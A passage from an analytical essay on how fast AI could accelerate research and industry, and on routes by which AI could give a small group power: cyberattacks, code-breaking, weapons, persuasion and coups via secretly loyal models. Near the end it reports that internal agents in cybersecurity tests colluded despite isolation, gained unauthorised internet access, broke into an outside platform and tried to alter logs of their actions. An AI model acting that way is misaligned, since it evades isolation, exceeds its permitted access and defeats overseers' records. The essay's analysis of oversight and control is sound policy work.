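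AI companies also face limits on how much work they can do in parallel. Part of a training run is a chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result. More chips can run more chains at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten a single chain. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI agents should be better at this than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in how many can work together. Copies also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with 100 copies of Einstein working on it than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it, though developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

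Nobody knows where the limit lies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this test, the argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates for an explosion but only a weak reason to doubt a large acceleration. The argument is stronger for research outside computing, which depends on things like production lines and patients that a laboratory can't copy as it would a program.

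### How much time faster design would save on a drug

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for each stage of developing a drug. The table compares these with what the durations would be if AI made the first three stages, which are mostly design, ten times as fast and changed nothing else.

| Stage | Typical years | With tenfold faster design |
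|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Choosing the most promising ones | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Improving them | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase I: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase II: first tests of whether it works | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.45 |

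If AI made drug design ten times faster, a company that began work at the start of 2027 would start selling its drug in mid-2036 instead of mid-2040, a saving of 30 per cent. Making design instantaneous would save only another five months. The tenfold speed-up is optimistic, because chemists still have to make the molecules and test them on cells.

Better design could increase the number of new drugs more than it shortens the time each one takes to develop. Paul and colleagues estimate that only about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and that they fail most often in phase II. If AI doubled the overall success rate, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, but patients would still wait more than nine years for the first of them.

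Governments can shorten the later stages if they want to badly enough. Moderna designed its covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Public money allowed companies to overlap the phases of their trials and start production before the results came in. The virus was also spreading so quickly that the trials produced results within months. Researchers testing an Alzheimer's drug have to wait to see whether patients decline more slowly, which can take well over a year however quickly officials act. An accurate simulation of the human body might replace some trials, but researchers would first have to compare its predictions with the results of real trials.

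This delay is worse for defence than for attack. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

Computer hardware has a similar problem. A developer can use better software in its research almost at once, but Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. New products may also need specialised materials that have no existing supply chain. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of electricity and capital could slow the growth of compute. So even if software and hardware research speed each other up enough for progress to accelerate, the pace of construction may still limit how fast it goes.

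### Robots that build robots

Construction might speed up if AI could also do the building. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, describe how this could happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. For example, an untrained person with a headset might repair a machine by following the AI's instructions. Robots would then take over the manual work, including making more robots. With existing physical technology, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

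Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the same yearly doubling from American economic data. The government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and treated workers as a product that factories could make. Binder then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half of the output went to people's needs instead of further growth, output would double every 20 months.

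These numbers are based on the assumption that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive price and that robots can do the manual work. They do not depend on any new inventions. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result, because both are a small part of what the economy would produce.

The estimate is much higher than the earlier textbook formula for a fully automated economy gives. If American capital is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5 per cent of its value each year, reinvesting everything gives growth of 1/3.5 − 0.05, or about 24 per cent, which doubles output in a little over three years. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of capital. The 3.5 figure covers all the country's capital, including houses and shops, which Binder's machine economy would have little use for. It would mainly make machinery, materials, energy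 and factories. Binder also counts physical output instead of GDP. As machine-made goods became cheaper, they would count for less in GDP, so factory output could double every year while official growth was much lower.

Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy has few of the necessary machines. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. The price of physical goods rises at first because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

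Robots are still a long way from what the argument requires. Binder, who is making the case for an explosion, cites folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what robots can do now, and accepts that today's AI systems are not close to doing everything people can. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. The growth rate partly reflects how expensive it is to program each robot's movements in advance, a cost that more capable AI would reduce.

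The machines themselves are a smaller obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, which assumes it does useful work 24 hours a day. At 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks, which would still be a very good investment.

The weakest step in the argument is from intellectual work to physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. But an engineer can design a valve without being able to fit one by touch in a cramped space, and there are far fewer recordings of that skill than of computer code. Faster AI research would help most if it found a way for AI to learn such skills from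 little data. Whether it can is uncertain, and broad capability depends on the same advance.

Binder answers the weak-link objection with an example. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people no longer needed for the other 19 tasks could do that one. That works if they can learn the task. A shop assistant could probably learn in a day how to load a lorry, but couldn't quickly replace a specialist who keeps a chip factory running.

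If robots become good enough, physical limits will delay growth by years instead of decades. Industrial output could then grow faster than it ever has, though much more slowly than software can improve. A laboratory might go through several generations of AI while the first large robot factory is being built.

### Opposition to data centres

AI companies need permission to build as well as materials, and permission has become harder to get. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures at 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that $64 billion of planned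 investment came to a halt in the third quarter.

These totals do not show that opposition is fading, because the third may use a different measure and a single very large project can change any of them. They also overstate the loss of computing power, since a delayed project may still go ahead and a cancelled one may be proposed again in a neighboring county. Anthropic's large commitments to buy compute suggest that developers still expect to find places to build.

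Developers that one county turns away may find it harder to move to another, though, because of organised opposition there. Data Center Watch reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled, across 49 states.

Statewide rules are harder for developers to avoid than one town's refusal. Legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums across 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* describes state and local governments restricting data centres before any developer has proposed one. New York's governor, for example, has launched a statewide moratorium on very large new data centres.

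Opposition to data centres could grow along with AI, because more data centres mean more people worried about their electricity bills and water. This would weaken the loop in which revenue buys compute, since each dollar would buy fewer chips or buy them later. It would do much less to slow researchers finding better algorithms on chips they already have.

### Delays by governments and developers

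Governments can also restrict the models directly. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's. Binder describes the first restriction as a temporary export control on Claude Fable 5, imposed days after its release. A government can evidently act within days when it has the legal power, but an order that stops a company from selling a model does not necessarily stop its researchers from using it.

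Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, but wants AI development to slow down enough to be safe.

Without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, or numerical settings, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models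 to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two analyses estimate what such delays would achieve: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

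| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
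| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they have, and the January run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one training run and would have spent the six weeks training that model further anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

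A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. The total slowdown is less than the time spent waiting, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A fixed wait should also matter more as AI progress speeds up. A 60-day wait is a sixth of the cycle if a new generation arrives once a year, but the full length of the cycle if one could arrive every two months. At that pace, the wait would begin to act as the minimum "generation time" that prevents runaway growth.

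Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also favours pausing AI R&D as soon as possible, which is some reason for him to find milder measures inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) more harshly compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But even if the estimates were several times too low, none of the measures in the table would be likely to provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

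### Whether competition would wear the limits down

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's figure of two or three days is compatible with this, because Anthropic's customers may get the new model six weeks later while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities hardly slows. A company that delays alone could therefore lose a lot of business without slowing that research much.

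In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. Parekh writes that when Amodei made a similar appeal in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had already dissented. Public agreement is easy to give, but it is some evidence that the companies would accept a limit that applied to all of them.

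Binder doubts that even a legal limit on automation would last. If one state banned the robots, factories would open next door, and countries that accepted them would become far richer than those that refused. For the limit to last, every government would have to keep refusing for as long as the technology existed. This is a serious argument about where goods are made. Binder's price forecast suggests that the temptation to allow robot factories would be strong, since a country that had them could undersell everyone else.

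Rules about what people may sell have lasted much better. Rich countries have required clinical trials for decades, even though any country could have attracted drug companies by dropping them. A company that wants to sell drugs in America has to satisfy American regulators wherever it makes them. A government could control AI doctors or lawyers in the same way. Competition would then push developers towards uses that don't need a licence to sell, including work they can do with their best models inside their own companies.

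## Power that does not depend on wide adoption

A developer that uses its best model only internally doesn't need customers to change how they work, and neither does an intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic change will be slow because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology. But in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an attacker can do harm without going through that adoption process.

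A government that wants to be stronger than its rivals may not need wide adoption either. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that automating ordinary work would add more to output than automating research. But a government that cares more about power than output could assign its AI researchers to the few fields that matter most for power, such as AI itself, chip design, cyber operations and weapons. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the United States produced in 1945 alone. It had no noticeable effect on productivity, but it gave the country a weapon that nobody else had.

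The project also employed around 130,000 people at its peak, mostly because it took enormous plants to make the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. A technology can therefore have a single user and still need a lot of equipment and labour. The table compares five ways AI might give a small group power over others.

| Route | Who has to use AI | Physical means | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
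| Cyber operations | One agency, company or gang | Compute and a network connection | Repaired software, back-ups, manual controls |
| Code-breaking | One intelligence service | Compute and intercepted messages, sometimes a quantum computer | New codes |
| Weapons research | One military and its suppliers | Laboratories, materials, test sites, factories | Deterrence, control of materials, rival weapons |
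| Persuading key officials | Anyone who can reach them | Almost none | Advisers, opponents, courts |
| Replacing staff | Much of a government or army | Computers, and machines that can use force | Laws, and staff who refuse to go along |

### Breaking into computers

Until recently, few experts could find serious flaws in well-tested software and combine several of them into a working attack. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* explains that Anthropic's Mythos Preview has automated much of this work, making it far cheaper. In April 2026, the model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a similar exercise and needed people to steer it.

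Blank (2026) argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that such models now favour attackers. One reason to think so is that an attacker can use a flaw the day it is discovered, while a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of installing a repair in time. The chance that at least one is still open to attack is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A criminal gang willing to take a ransom from any hospital therefore has a good chance of finding a vulnerable one, even if the defenders are very diligent.

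Unlike a criminal, an attacker who wants power over a whole country may need many attacks to succeed at once. A state that tried to shut down a rival's electricity might have to disable ten control centres at the same moment. With an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each, it would disable all ten only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). The odds improve if all ten centres run the same software, because one flaw may then give access to all of them. Even so, a model can make crime much easier without giving anyone a reliable way to defeat a state.

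Defenders can use the same models. Kapoor and Narayanan point to programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. But they became mainly defensive tools, partly because a program's maintainers can examine it more closely than outsiders can. Chan and colleagues likewise think that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in digital fields, though they note that human procedures may still slow defenders.

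This is a good argument about companies like Google, which maintain their own software and can repair it quickly, but a weaker one about a school or a small hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition, and recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies almost always want to repair the flaws they find, as Hyperdimensional notes, but a government, or a contractor that sells hacking services to one, may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it.

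### Who gets the model first

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start over attackers. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the company at first released Mythos Preview only to a fixed set of critical-infrastructure companies, through Project Glasswing. Before most attackers had anything comparable, the partners could start fixing the thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos found. The legal journal Just Security reports that Glasswing had eleven founding partners and that OpenAI had a parallel programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

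The head start is probably useful but too short. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* quotes Anthropic's estimate that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and it expects Chinese companies to reach the same level soon.

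Restricting a model's release also hinders defence. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that strict release rules hold back the start-ups and independent researchers who would invent better protection. A hospital that is not a Glasswing partner benefits when a partner repairs software the hospital uses, but it can't use the model to check its own old booking system. Those with the weakest defences are unlikely to be the first to get access.

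Internal deployment makes this problem worse. Before a model is released, only the developer's staff and anyone who has stolen it or infiltrated the company can use it to look for flaws. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) also cites a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that made such assessments. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the claims come from OpenAI and the Financial Times.

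A developer acting alone would still struggle to use this period to gain power. It could break into many systems, but it has no police force or army to exploit what it found, and its own government could arrest its managers. A government with privileged access to the model is the more plausible danger, because it already has agencies that know how to use stolen information.

### From a way in to lasting control

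A successful cyberattack often brings only a temporary gain. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed around a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

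To keep control, an attacker has to stay inside the network while the defenders look for the intrusion, replace machines and change passwords. The attacker then has to use that control to gain something, such as a concession from the victim's government, but a threat to cause a blackout becomes less frightening once people know that blackouts end. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that Mythos will lead to persistent low-level conflict across American military networks and supply lines rather than a decisive strike.

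That seems the best guess for models like those of 2026, but it may be too optimistic for a much stronger model, which could search for new ways in as fast as defenders closed the old ones. The outcome would then depend on whether the defenders had a model of about the same strength. Some damage would also take longer than six hours to repair. For example, an attacker who physically wrecked large transformers could leave a region short of electricity for months, because manufacturers build replacements to order.

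### Breaking codes

Blank recalls that for about a decade security experts had expected the great shock to come from a quantum computer that could break the codes protecting most of the internet. AI has now begun to affect the same field by finding new mathematics.

Code-breaking suits a small, secretive user better than any other route to power, because it works best when nobody else knows about it. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on German naval codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to its U-boats' Enigma machines in February 1942, the British could not read most of the U-boats' messages for about ten months. Even when they could read the messages, they needed ships and aircraft to act on them.

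On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain lattice problems much faster than expected.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two American standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes. On 3 December the American standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards. To gain power this way, an attacker would need a large quantum computer as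 well as the algorithm.

Other, unpublished discoveries bear more directly on power. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that they concern codes now in use and are separate from the lattice results. They led American officials to urge a faster switch to new codes, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

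Outsiders can't judge how serious these unpublished weaknesses are. But for some period, a few people at two companies knew things about the world's codes that almost nobody else did. They learned them from models in internal use, so this advantage didn't depend on wide adoption. The companies told the government, as one would hope, but a company or state with other intentions could have kept quiet.

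Protection, by contrast, needs almost everyone to act. Each bank, phone maker and ministry has to install new codes, and some equipment is too old to update. New codes also can't protect messages that an intelligence service recorded years ago and can now read. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully but not slow their work, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, defenders who don't look for the weaknesses will learn about them later than attackers do.

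### Weapons, and protection that has to reach everyone

The imbalance is largest in biology because of the difference between viruses and vaccines that Chan and colleagues describe. One group could start an outbreak, but millions of people would have to help stop it.

At its fastest, in April 2021, the American covid vaccination campaign delivered about 3.4 million doses a day. At that rate, giving two doses each to 330 million people would take more than six months, even if all the doses were ready on the first day. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow a thousandfold in the first fifty days. By then, only about a quarter of the doses would have been given. A vaccine does not have to reach everyone to slow an outbreak, and people can also stay at home or wear masks. But even if AI designed the virus and the vaccine equally quickly, the defenders would still be far behind.

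However, an attacker has to make the virus before it can spread. Kapoor and Narayanan list the steps that remain after AI has supplied the information: obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment, and learning practical laboratory skills. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make these steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

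These proposals should work better against a small group than against a state, which already has laboratories and can make its own materials. The main restraint on a state is that a contagious disease would also reach its own people. A biological weapon is therefore a poor tool for gaining power, though that may not deter someone who only wants to destroy.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. But most weapons are made in factories, so the delays in building physical things apply here too. Thompson notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Similarly, an AI system that designs a better jet can't build it. Software for existing weapons is the exception, since a better program for steering drones could reach thousands of them overnight.

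### Nuclear deterrence

To be decisive, a lead over a nuclear power would also have to overcome that country's ability to strike back. Suppose the weaker country keeps eight missile submarines at sea, and AI gives the stronger one a 90 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all eight is about 43 per cent (0.9^8), and a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. The stronger country would need to be almost certain of success before trying. AI could improve the odds by analysing sonar and satellite data, but enough sensors would first have to be placed in the ocean.

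History also suggests that even a monopoly on a powerful weapon gives less control than one might expect. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. American leaders were unwilling to use the bomb to stop these moves, and they had few bombs.

Deterrence protects a state from open attack, but it does little against spying, theft or a seizure of power by the state's own leaders. It can also break down if one side believes it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could give rivals a reason to threaten or take pre-emptive action. Rivals might do so even if the lead were not real. If a government kept a very strong model secret and used it for military research, its rivals would have to guess what the model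 could do, and fear might lead them to overestimate it.

### Persuading the people who decide

A group can gain power without military force by persuading a few officials. Chan and colleagues mention that people with privileged or secret access to a frontier system could attempt targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. This needs almost no equipment. The user might be a lobbyist, a foreign intelligence service or an official's own adviser, and the target might never know that AI was involved.

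In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that trained people with simple tools are already close to the best possible performance at these tasks, unlike in chess, where raw calculation gives a machine a large advantage.

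*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely another tool. Their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting now looks less likely to hold than when they made it. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. A tie is still consistent with the prediction.

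Persuasion is harder to test, and the prediction may cover the wrong case, because an official doesn't have to act against his own interest to help someone seize power. He might want a promotion, fear a scandal or believe a false intelligence report. A system that could predict which of these would sway a particular official could help someone seize power even if it were no more persuasive a speaker than a good lawyer.

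The usual protection against an official being fooled is that important decisions need agreement from several people who do not trust one another. A minister who has been fooled still has to convince colleagues, and perhaps a court. This also limits the power of a secret model used only inside a company, because the model has no formal authority over government decisions. The protection is weaker where one person can act alone and quickly, as in ordering a military strike.

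### Doing without the people who might refuse

Anyone who seizes a country by force needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commandos of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Chan and colleagues argue that automating key functions of the state could, in the longer run, reduce the number of people whose consent a coup would need.

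Chan and colleagues cite *AI-enabled coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea and describe three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that stays hidden while the government installs them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before anyone can respond.

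The first of these routes does depend on wide adoption. A president can't dismiss a disobedient army until machines can do its work, and armies and ministries adopt technology slowly. Commanders and legislators would also see the change coming. This route is therefore the least immediate, though a state that automated its security forces for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, might remove the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders, without anyone intending a coup.

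Internal deployment increases the danger of secret loyalty more than any other danger. A few people could create a secretly loyal model if they had access to its training or had corrupted an earlier model, and they could do so long before any government agency buys the product. If AI systems make up most of the staff building a model, fewer people are in a position to notice the tampering. Researchers can test for hidden behaviour, but failing to find any does not prove that there is none.

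Sole access is the most immediate of the three. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* notes that the disruptive routes to a coup only work if attackers move faster than defenders, so a programme like Glasswing reduces the risk by repairing systems first. That is sensible for hackers outside the programme, but the repairs don't help much if the people planning the coup work for the developer or for a government with privileged access.

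Chan and colleagues suggest several precautions. Governments could publish important information about the AI systems they use, buy AI tools that help one branch of government check another, and require AI systems to follow the law. Citizens' groups could have timely access to good models so they can detect and contest abuses. All these measures would take time to set up, and a leader who intended to abuse AI would have a reason to delay them.

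### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general reply to these worries in their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power matters more than intelligence. A highly capable AI system with no bank account, no network connection and no authority to give orders can change very little. It gets those things from people, who can withhold them.

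Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A company can let a program read only the files it needs, keep a log of what the program does, and require a second approval for large payments. Auditors can inspect the system, and a separate mechanism can shut it down. However cleverly a system rewrites its own code, it can't give itself the second approval for a payment. For this reason, the *Guide* says that AI cannot overcome such limits simply by working to "improve its own technical design", and it does not expect recursive self-improvement to produce a superintelligence that can do as it likes.

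They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI too, not with people who have none. An auditor can use one model to check another, and a defender can use Mythos to repair the flaws an attacker would exploit. The outcome depends on whether the people and machines on one side can together outdo those on the other.

From this they conclude that society should rely on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Keeping AI in a few trusted hands is a poor substitute, because techniques spread and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that governments could control. If restricting access fails, everyone is unprepared at once. Narayanan adds in his talk that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power, one of the dangers they are meant to prevent.

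This is a strong argument against the idea that a very intelligent machine would automatically rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that, for catastrophes, each step from a capability to permanent harm needs its own evidence, and that safeguards could block any step. The electricity supply in Ukraine and the blockade of Berlin both support this reasoning.

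But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the power of AI systems, while the routes in this section mostly concern people who use AI. An intelligence service already has money, legal authority and staff, and lacks only the capability. If a better model supplies that, the only outside limits on the service are other states and its own country's courts. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also explicitly excludes military AI, which they agree is an area of concern.

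A second difficulty is that the outside limits consist largely of software and people. Permissions, logs and shutdown mechanisms are software, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may find flaws in them. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents found a way to communicate, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions.

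This is good evidence that limits that seem reliable in theory can fail, even at a leading company and with agents that nobody was using as a weapon, but it isn't evidence that AI can take lasting control of anything. Chan and colleagues treat a persistent, hard-to-contain network as something more capable systems might achieve later. Three months before the break-in, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should see Mythos as a loss-of-control problem as well as a misuse problem. The break-in makes that advice look sound.

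### Whether outside limits reach inside the company

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. This is true of a product, which a hospital can refuse to buy, a regulator can forbid, and an insurer can charge more to cover. Few of these opportunities exist when a developer or a government uses a model internally. Chan and colleagues point out that systems that automate AI research are used inside companies first, and that outsiders might not see how far the automation has gone.

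A company that uses its AI only internally still faces limits. Employees can object, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did, or go to the press. The company also depends on chips, electricity and investors, and must obey the law of the country where its data centres are. But these checks work slowly or depend on somebody finding out, and a company whose AI agents do most of the work has fewer employees who might object.

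Chan and colleagues therefore propose that independent evaluators test the most capable systems before a company uses them internally, or work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that limits should be external, and they already favour auditing and transparency requirements. Inspectors would help most against a rogue group within a company, and much less against the government that employed them. Chan and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours.

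On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes a post that makes a more radical proposal. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. According to the post, this would both slow recursive self-improvement and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. It would reduce the imbalance, but the leader would have to help its competitors catch up, and "everyone else" includes people who want to use the model for attacks.

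Internal deployment could also undermine the argument for resilience, which assumes that defenders can use the best models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which they present mainly as a reason to prepare for misuse. Wide availability is just as necessary for defence, because a bank can check its software with the best model only if it has access to that model. If developers or governments kept their strongest systems to themselves, outside attackers would be weaker, but everyone else would have to defend themselves against the owners with older tools. A year's delay in access could matter a great deal during fast progress, though a few weeks would hardly matter to most defenders, who take longer than that to install a software fix.

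## Whether one company or state would pull ahead

The harm from delayed access depends on how far ahead the owners of the best model get in the meantime, because power is relative. If AI doubled the pace of research at every company and in every country at once, they would all have better technology, but their ranking might not change. A single company or country could gain a great deal of power over the rest if AI doubled only its pace, even if the others were improving too.

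### How a speed-up changes a lead

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI doubles its pace for a year while the rival carries on as before. The leader makes two years' worth of progress and the rival makes one. The gap grows from half a year to a year and a half of progress at the rival's pace:

new gap = old gap + (leader's pace − rival's pace) × time

The rival might instead copy everything the leader does and stay six months behind. But the leader now does as much work in six months as it used to do in a year, so the gap in ability has doubled.

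| After one year | Gap, in progress at the old pace | How long ago the leader was where the rival is now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18 months | 9 months |
| The rival copies everything after six months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Both double their pace on the same day | 6 months | 3 months |

Evaluators usually publish the calendar lag, shown in the last column, because they can get it by matching a new model with an older one. It can be misleading, because when only the leader speeds up, the gap triples but the lag grows by only 50%.

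### What widens a lead

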